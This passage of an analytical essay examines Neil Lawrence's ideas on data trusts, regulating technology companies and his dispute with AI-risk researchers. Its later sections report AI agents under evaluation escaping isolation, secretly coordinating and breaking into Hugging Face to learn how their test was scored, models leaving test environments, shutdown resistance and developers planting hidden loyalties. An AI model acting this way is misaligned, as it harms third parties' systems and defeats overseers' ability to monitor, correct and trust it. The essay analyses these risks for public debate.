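The Data Trusts Initiative set out to test the idea in practice. A donation from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funded it, according to *Data Trusts Initiative*, a page by Lawrence's research group, ML@CL. The initiative announced its first two pilots in March 2022 (Gardner, 2022). By January 2023 there was a third, and University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2023) described the projects' leaders as creating "real-world data trusts".

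One pilot was in Brixham, a fishing town in Devon, where two architects wanted residents to decide together how to use local data, such as data on health and the environment. Prospect Brixham's *Our Data Our Place* (2022) promised a year-long project to establish a community data trust, with workshops and a data competition. Prospect Brixham still exists, and the University of Plymouth's *Stories of Us* (2026) lists it as a partner in a project on how much say people have over their neighbourhoods.

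The Scottish pilot grew out of Born in Scotland, a study that follows pregnant women and their children. The University of Warwick's *Research Outputs* (2023) lists a blog, an animation and an infographic. Almost three years after the launch, Born in Scotland's *Participant Information Sheet* (2025) invited families to discuss their "views and preferences" about data trusts, which suggests the project was still at the consultation stage.

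The third pilot produced the best evidence. In May 2021 the NHS announced a new system for collecting family doctors' records in England that included patients unless they opted out. More than a million people opted out within a month, and the NHS paused the scheme. Redhead, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the promise of UK health data*, asked why so many had opted out and whether a data trust would have changed their minds. They surveyed 184 patients and 86 doctors, interviewed 18 people and held two focus groups with 22 participants in all.

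Most focus group participants were happy for their records to support research that helped the NHS, but they distrusted private companies and anyone who might profit. They generally liked the idea of a trust, especially one with patients in charge, although some feared a "compliant board of trustees" or another isolated store of data. Redhead and colleagues recommend a charity, because the directors of an ordinary company owe their duties to the company, not the patients. They recruited the focus groups through a patients' newsletter, so the participants probably knew and cared more about health policy than most people do.

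The team never aimed to set up a working trust. It later built a website where patients could control how researchers used their records, and tested it with two more focus groups. The University of Manchester's *General Practice Data Trust (GPDT) Projects* reports broad support but names patients' limited understanding of health data as the biggest obstacle.

None of the three pilots seems to have become a trust that holds people's rights and uses them to bargain. The million opt-outs are better evidence for Lawrence's theory than anything the pilots built. A large group withdrew valuable data at the same time, and a powerful institution stopped. They did this without trustees because the NHS had given them a simple way to refuse and needed their records, but few technology companies meet either condition.

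Delacroix and Lawrence had foreseen that few people would join a trust voluntarily, and that those who did might be the ones who least needed protection. They suggested enrolling everyone in a publicly funded default trust, as employers do with pensions, and reminding people that they could switch. The NHS's experience makes this look risky. *Data Trusts* (2019), the Alan Turing Institute and Jesus College Intellectual Forum's note of a workshop that Lawrence helped to organise, identified both merits and dangers in automatic enrolment. It also warned of "trust-washing", where organisations use the name "data trust" for schemes that give the public no real say.

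Nobody has found a steady source of money either. Redhead and colleagues mention subscriptions and charges for access to data. Subscriptions would put off poorer members, and access charges would tempt trustees to approve more sharing. Delacroix and Lawrence raise the possibility of public funding, on the grounds that trustees, like doctors, would protect vulnerable people. Philanthropy has paid for most of the experiments so far, but donors move on to other causes. Mozilla's Data Futures Lab, which supported similar work, ran as a separate project from 2021 to 2024, according to the Siegel Family Endowment (2024).

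### Models trained on public text

Lawrence designed data trusts to deal with companies that collect data on their own users. Large language models, however, are trained on internet text by novelists, journalists and forum users, who often have no account with the developer. Much of this text is not personal data about its author, so the GDPR's rights apply poorly to it, and a trust that holds only those rights has little to bargain with.

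Delacroix has taken up this problem. In *Data Rivers*, she observes that AI companies are making themselves heard in copyright disputes while the public has no reliable way to influence the outcome. Aplin, Arisi and Delacroix (2026), in *Building Sustainable Data Ecosystems for Generative AI*, argue that an individual right to opt out is too weak, since authors would have to find every copy of their work, follow a different procedure on each site and pay to enforce their choice. They recommend collective bargaining and ask the government to pilot data trusts or cooperatives in particular creative sectors. Writers and musicians already have unions and collecting societies, so these sectors are a more promising place to start than the general public. But the paper came seven years after the 2019 article and still asks for pilots and legal clarity about data rights.

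### Open software and stronger professions

In *The Open Society and its AI*, Lawrence discusses the institutions that should be able to check software companies. He first calls for open development, in which outsiders can read a program's code and follow changes to it. He believes Fujitsu could not have kept claiming that the Post Office's Horizon system was sound if the code had been open. Defendants' experts would certainly have had more to examine, but someone would still have had to pay them and a court would have had to listen to them.

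He also wants professionals to be able to question the systems they depend on. If a program refuses someone a benefit, a council officer should be able to find out which records it used and what would have changed the result, without waiting for the supplier's engineers. Lawrence calls this a mammoth task but thinks language models that write code could make it possible, because they could let people who aren't programmers examine and adapt software. The most capable of these models come from large companies, so the officer might shift some of their dependence from the original supplier to one of those companies.

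The public dialogues that ai@cam runs extend the same idea to people outside the professions. Participants hear from specialists, then discuss at length where they would accept a technology and on what conditions. The 2019 workshop note reports that dialogues about data consistently find that people want more say in how organisations use it. A council that listens may buy better software or drop a bad plan, but the participants have no power over the companies that supply the software.

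Open code, like free AI models, does not necessarily spread power, because the cloud companies still own the data centres. Lawrence's institutional remedies would make mistakes like Horizon easier to find and correct. That is a considerable benefit, but a company could accept all the remedies and remain just as large.

### European capacity

Lawrence also wants Europe to build more of the technology itself. In an interview with SPRIND about an initiative to support European AI teams, he said the continent has a "massive human capital advantage" over the United States and China. He expects AI to change how every business and public body handles information, and thinks Europeans can invent what comes next. He objects to talk of an AI race because he blames it for Europe's loss of confidence.

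Lawrence is right that a race is a poor metaphor for a technology with so many uses. A hospital in Lyon doesn't lose anything because a laboratory in California released a better model first. But he gives no figures for the advantage in skilled people, and those people need computers. European capacity would do more to limit the power of Amazon, Microsoft and Google if it included data centres those companies did not control.

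### The 2023 letter and the competition regime

On 6 June, Lawrence (2023) wrote to Chloe Smith, then the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology. He backed the government's plan to strengthen existing regulators and watch for new problems, and named four measures already under way as practical answers to the risks.

| Measure named in the letter | What became of it | Who has to comply |
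|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Bill | Became law in October 2023. Ofcom, the communications regulator, could enforce its duties on illegal content from March 2025 and on protecting children from that July | Social networks, search engines and other sites that carry users' posts |
| Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill | Became law in May 2024. Its regime for the largest digital firms started in January 2025 | Firms that the competition regulator designates |
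| Data intermediaries (bodies that manage data for others, including data trusts) | The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers set up schemes in which customers authorise a third party to obtain their data from a company | Companies in the sectors that ministers choose |
| Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | The government made it compulsory for central departments in 2024. They publish a record of the algorithms they use in decisions | Public bodies |

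The competition regime addresses corporate power most directly. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a company "strategic market status" if it has substantial and entrenched power in a digital activity. The CMA can then set rules for that company, including rules that its products must work with those of rivals, and can fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking them. In October 2025 the CMA designated Google in general search, and then Apple and Google in mobile platforms.

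A designation changes nothing until the CMA sets rules, and it has moved carefully. In January 2026 it proposed that publishers should be able to keep their material out of Google's AI-written search summaries. This would give them by regulation some of the control that Delacroix hopes creators will win by bargaining. The next month it proposed to accept commitments from Apple and Google on the fair treatment of app developers instead of imposing formal rules. Ministers had pressed the regulator to do more for economic growth, and in January 2025 they replaced its chair with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. AI developers also depend more on chips and data centres than on search engines and phones. A CMA inquiry recommended in July 2025 that the authority consider designating Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing, which would bring regulation closer to that dependence.

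Ruhaak doubts that competition is the right goal. She argues that breaking up a social network would scatter people's friends across several services, whose owners would have an even stronger motive to make them addictive. She thinks people want to leave Facebook and still talk to their friends. The British regime can in principle make this possible without a break-up, by requiring a designated company to connect its service with those of its rivals.

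Of Lawrence's recommendations, the competition regime is the only measure in force designed to reduce a dominant company's hold on its market. The Online Safety Act can force large companies to behave differently, but it doesn't weaken their market position, and small sites find its duties harder to afford. The transparency standard lets citizens see what their own government is doing. Data trusts could limit corporate power if Parliament let trustees exercise members' rights and obliged companies to deal with them, but the 2025 Act does only a small part of this. Lawrence presented trusts in 2016 as a way for people to organise from below, but like the competition regime, they would depend on the state to make large companies cooperate.

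## The disagreement with researchers who fear losing control of AI

Lawrence's remedies all assume that a company can control its own AI if it takes enough care and answers to somebody outside it. Researchers who fear losing control of AI doubt this. They worry that an AI system could act against human intentions and that nobody, including its owners, could stop or correct it.

These researchers worry that a model may learn to pursue something slightly different from what its developers meant, because they train it by rewarding results they can measure rather than writing its goals line by line. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more computers, more money and fewer interruptions. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.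 In a weak machine this is a nuisance, but a system that planned and wrote software better than its supervisors might gather resources and evade correction until they could do nothing about it.

Lawrence rejects this for several separate reasons, some much better than others. He answered Musk and Hawking in 2015, and the next year he published a critical discussion of *Superintelligence*, the book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the argument at length. Safety researchers seem to have rarely answered Lawrence by name. The replies most relevant to his arguments come from people who were addressing the public or one another.

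### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Lawrence told the podcaster John Koetsier, in *AGI*, that building a general intelligence makes as much sense as building an "artificial general vehicle". A bicycle suits a commuter who wants exercise and a spy plane suits a government that needs to outrun missiles, but no vehicle does both jobs. Extra carrying capacity adds weight, which reduces speed. Lawrence sees similar trade-offs in minds. Careful planning works well when a task goes as expected and improvising works better when it doesn't, but people have to choose an approach before they know which kind of task it is.

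Lawrence also objects to the origins of the idea of general intelligence. The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced the term, and Lawrence links it to the eugenics of Francis Galton, who wanted Britain to breed cleverer people. He sees similar thinking in the demand for a better AI than China's. This history is a good reason to be careful about ranking people on a single scale, but we can learn little from it about what a machine can do.

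The vehicle comparison is a stronger argument, and it counts against the idea of a ladder with insects at the bottom, people in the middle and a superintelligence at the top. But software avoids some of the trade-offs that limit vehicles. A company can run one copy of a model that plans and another that improvises, then keep the better result, much as a haulage firm can own a mixed fleet instead of an all-purpose vehicle.

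A dangerous system also wouldn't need every kind of intelligence. Lawrence points out that AI has made little progress in reproducing the no-look passes of the American football player Patrick Mahomes. But a system that couldn't make those passes could be very hard to stop if it were far better than people at finding weaknesses in software, raising money and persuading officials.

In 2015 Lawrence could reasonably say that the machines Musk and Hawking feared were beyond what researchers could foresee, but that remark is now out of date. As of December 2026, general-purpose models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The Decoder, in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026), reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a geometry conjecture Paul Erdős posed in 1946, and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the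 proof. A single general-purpose model can now write programs, translate and do mathematics, which is more generality than the vehicle comparison suggests.

Good's prediction of machines that design ever better machines has less support so far. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method that matched a recent human-designed one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

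### Bandwidth, mortality and vulnerability

Lawrence argues that human intelligence grew out of human limits. Because people communicate slowly, they have to guess what others want. Someone who knows a friend well can bring the right coffee without asking. Strangers can do something similar because they share a culture, whose stories and ideas let them convey a lot in a few words. People also die, so the time they give to a cause or a company means something to others. Lawrence told Hg that it is "simply absurd" to expect a computer to replace all this.

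Lawrence thinks machines have some access to human culture. He calls a large language model a "human analogue machine", comparing it to analogue computers such as the MONIAC, which used flowing water to model the flow of money in an economy. To predict the next word across a vast amount of text, a model has to develop internal states that correspond to human ideas. He thinks this could let ordinary people steer a computer in their own language, without depending on whatever software a large company chooses to sell them. He considers that transformational, but not a step towards AGI.

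Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, starts from the same difference in communication speed but draws the opposite conclusion. He wasn't answering Lawrence. If a thousand copies of a model each study different material, they can combine the changes to their adjustable numbers because their structures are identical, and each copy then has what all of them learned. A thousand people who had read different books would have to explain them to one another in speech. Hinton thinks this ability to share learning may make digital intelligence a better form of intelligence than ours, and it is one reason he became alarmed.

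Lawrence and Hinton can both be right about the facts. Slow communication may well explain why human minds are as they are, and a machine without that limit will probably never have a mind quite like ours. But it might not need one to be dangerous, just as an aeroplane doesn't need to flap its wings to fly. To rule out that danger, Lawrence would need to show that only human-like intelligence gives power over the world, and his argument from bandwidth doesn't show that.

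Lawrence gave Koetsier a further reply: the machine has speed while people have complexity, and a fast system with no understanding of a culture can wreck it. He compares this with the steam engine. James Watt worried about boilers bursting, but he could not have known what burning coal would do to the atmosphere over two centuries. Lawrence thinks this is the right way to think about AI's dangers, instead of imagining a superintelligence. His warning is serious, but he also concedes a good deal to the other side by accepting that a technology can do enormous damage that nobody intended and that people may notice too late.

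Norman Lewis makes a different criticism of *The Atomic Human*. Without defending superintelligence, he argues that the book underrates human agency, people's capacity to decide what they want and act on it. The criticism has some merit. Vulnerability can explain why a promise involves sacrifice, but it can't by itself explain why people write constitutions, since animals are vulnerable too and don't write them. Lawrence does leave room for choice when he tells Koetsier that there is no ultimate answer to what people should aim for and that groups have to decide it for themselves. But he gives choice much less weight than human weakness, even though his politics depend on people being able to choose and act, as when a profession takes back control of its software.

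### What accountability can and cannot do

Lawrence thinks that, in practice, vulnerability makes people accountable. He told Koetsier about the Code of Hammurabi, the Babylonian laws under which a judge could send some difficult cases to the river and let the gods decide whether the accused survived. This suited the judge, who could no longer make a mistake. Lawrence fears that officials will use AI in the same way. He wants decisions to be made by people who can imagine losing a child or struggling as a single parent, and who will lose their reputation if the decision is corrupt. He accepts that a machine may make a better decision in many cases, but he still wants a person to take responsibility for it.

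This is a good argument about who should decide, but we can't infer from it what machines will do. A system that cannot bear responsibility can still cause harm, as a computer virus does. Lawrence told Hg that machines can't have agency in the philosophical sense, because agency requires vulnerabilities that people share. Safety researchers use "agent" in a more modest sense, to mean a system that chooses actions that lead towards a goal. A chess program is an agent in this sense, and it can beat the best human players without having a reputation to lose or feelings about winning. Losing control of an AI system likewise doesn't require the system to be sentient or to resemble a person.

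If Lawrence is right that a machine has nothing at stake, the danger may be even greater. Societies restrain powerful people partly by threatening them with prison, disgrace or dismissal, and these threats work because people are vulnerable. They would not deter such a machine, so its designers would have to make it safe in some other way.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has publicly worked through similar doubts, though without discussing Lawrence. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (October 2026), he sorted the debate into layers, starting with the objections that occur to people first, then the usual replies, then the answers to those, and so on. He admits that until recently his own objections came from the first layer. In January 2025, for example, he argued to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn of extinction, that an AI would need wants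 before it could want to kill anyone. Lawrence's argument about agency is more sophisticated, but it has to answer the same point, that a system can pursue a goal without wanting anything in the human sense.

Gowers says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular view, and he joined the advisory panel of a new mathematical institute for AI safety because he doesn't know how worried he ought to be. Its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, announced that he was giving up mathematical research just after he won a Fields Medal, one of the subject's highest honours. Gowers argues for the institute with a simple calculation: if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected saving would be about eight million lives, a thousandth of the world's population. The arithmetic is correct, but it is hard to know whether any piece of research has cut the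 probability by that much, or at all. Gowers's care about what he doesn't know still contrasts with Lawrence's remark to Hg that very clever people's belief in superintelligence is "stupid".

### Who gains from talk of AGI

Lawrence also explains the belief by the interests it serves. He told Koetsier that investors value the big technology companies on the expectation that they will own AI, so AGI becomes part of the companies' story whether or not the people inside believe in it. He thinks the story also discourages everybody else. If small business owners hear that superintelligence will soon make today's work meaningless, they have little reason to sort out their records or try a modest use of AI. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, similarly charges that the AI industry itself has imposed the story of extinction on the public.

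Ball wrote after a resignation that makes the charge harder to sustain. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he accused the companies of racing towards a superintelligence that improves itself. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) reports that Coxon also said executives sound calmer in the press than in private, and that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Axios, 2026) adds that Coxon gave up his shares, so he would not profit if his warning made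 Anthropic look more powerful.

Lawrence returned to the subject three weeks later as the guest on the Health Foundation's *Should we worry about AI in health care?* (2026), a podcast episode about how worried people should be after "a slew of doomsday headlines". He has often preferred to discuss health care. He had told Hg that the members of the public he listens to at ai@cam's dialogues consistently ask for better health care, education and social care, and that technology companies consistently fail to provide it.

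Coxon's resignation doesn't refute the careful version of Lawrence's charge, since a belief can be sincere and still spread because it is good for business. But that version gives no reason to think the belief is false. Investors like to hear that superintelligence is coming, but they have much less reason to like hearing that it may kill them. Warnings can still help a large company if they lead to rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. That explanation works poorly for Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely. It also works poorly for Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, who want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, because that policy would destroy the business plans that Lawrence thinks the warnings protect.

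Surveys don't support Lawrence's claim that hardly any of his colleagues expect a superintelligence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, and expertise in building AI doesn't make anyone good at forecasting it, but a great many of Lawrence's colleagues still take the possibility seriously.

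### The July 2026 break-in

An incident in July 2026 tests both sides' arguments. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation in August. OpenAI had supposedly isolated the agents, but about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unapproved message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Anthropic's models also got out of their test environments that summer, according to Huamani (2026).

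This incident makes it hard to keep treating rogue behaviour as science fiction. The agents found that some information would help them reach their goal and, without being asked, attacked another company's computers to get it. This is close to the pattern that safety researchers had described for years, and it required no mortality, shared culture or single scale of intelligence. But the incident fell far short of what those researchers fear most. The agents were seeking information about a test, and people were able to investigate afterwards and tighten the rules.

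The break-in also fits Lawrence's description of companies that cannot foresee what their software will do, since a leading company didn't know what its own agents were saying to one another. He co-founded Trent AI to secure agents, so he doesn't think they are harmless. In November California sued OpenAI over the actions of its agents, which could not be sued themselves, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of weak safeguards. To that extent, Lawrence's principle that people must answer for machines worked as he would wish. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and it would be no help after a failure large enough to destroy the courts.

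Lawrence had already given his own account of losing control in 2025. Asked whether machines might get beyond human control, he told Phelan, in *AI is not our enemy*, that "to the extent that it could happen, it has already happened". He meant that digital systems had taken judgement away from people in banking, law and accounting, such as the bank clerk who can no longer correct a ledger. He said a nurse might now spend 30 per cent of her time entering data into a system she can't change.

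The clerk's loss of control is real, but it differs from the loss that safety researchers fear. The bank has taken control from the clerk and could give it back by changing its software. Safety researchers worry that the bank would lose control too. The July incident was briefly a case of this second kind, and Lawrence's "to the extent that it could happen" seems to rule that kind out too quickly.

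### Safety research on concentrated power

Lawrence's sharpest criticism of the idea of existential risk is that it conflates a great imbalance of power with decisions that machines make without people. He told Koetsier that an entity that dominated society and decided everything automatically would certainly be terrible, but that the domination is already bad. He expects it to cause a breakdown long before any superintelligence arrives. His example is the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed millions of computers around the world in July 2024. He compares such systems to Britain's elms, which spread as near-identical copies and so nearly all die of the same disease.

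Some safety researchers now share much of this concern. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that today anyone who seizes a country needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. A leader who could replace them with obedient AI systems would no longer face that check. The paper also warns that a developer could build hidden loyalties into the systems it sells to a government, and that a few people might keep the most powerful models for themselves. It shares Lawrence's worry about who controls the software, though the forms of rule by the few it describes would be much more violent than anything in his essays.

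*Gradual Disempowerment* by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) comes closer still to Lawrence's position. It argues that governments and companies serve people fairly well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, and people will have less power to make them, even without a coup or sudden takeover. Lawrence's clerk who can no longer correct the ledger would fit easily into this account. Like Stead and Hobbs, neither group was replying to Lawrence.

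These researchers differ from Lawrence over how capable AI will become. Davidson and colleagues worry because they expect machines that can do the work of an army or a civil service. Lawrence thinks some human contribution will always be irreplaceable, which gives him a more hopeful view of the professions. If he is wrong about the limits of machines, his argument about power becomes more urgent, because the companies he distrusts would no longer need many people's cooperation.

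### Where the policies agree and where they clash

Both sides want outsiders to examine what AI companies do. After its cyber incidents, Anthropic called for developers to slow down together in a way that others could verify. The University of Surrey commentary *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions over how frontier models are trained* welcomed this but argued that the company should accept independent scrutiny of how it trains its models in return. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) write in *AI's existential crisis* that the public funds and fuels this technology and should demand more than promises of economic growth from companies that warn about their own products. Lawrence and safety researchers could support both demands, since neither depends on believing in superintelligence or a digital oligarchy.

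Lawrence and these researchers disagree about who should be allowed to build the most powerful systems. Many safety researchers want an international treaty to slow development, and some want a ban or a small number of closely supervised projects. Lawrence told Koetsier that a central group of thinkers who try to foresee what might go wrong "never works". He would send experts out to learn from the nurses, teachers and police officers who have to use the systems. He imagines a teacher in Quebec who has a good idea for French-speaking pupils and can build it herself, without waiting for Google to take an interest in the province. His remedies reflect the same preference for dispersed development.

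Spreading a technology widely reduces the danger of concentrated power but may increase the danger of losing control of the technology. If every organisation with a very powerful model had a 1 per cent chance each year of losing control of it disastrously, the chance of at least one disaster in a year would be about 3 per cent with three such organisations and about 95 per cent with 300. But three organisations could dominate everybody else much more easily than 300 could. These figures are invented, and they assume that the failures are independent and that other people's AI could not contain them. Lawrence would reject even the 1 per cent. But anyone who accepts a small risk of losing control has to weigh it against the concentration of power that central control would bring.

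A compromise would be to supervise only the few most powerful models and leave everyone free to build with the rest. The teacher in Quebec doesn't need a model that can break into other companies' computers. But this compromise would be hard to maintain as prices fall, because a model that needs close supervision one year may be cheap enough for a school to run a few years later.
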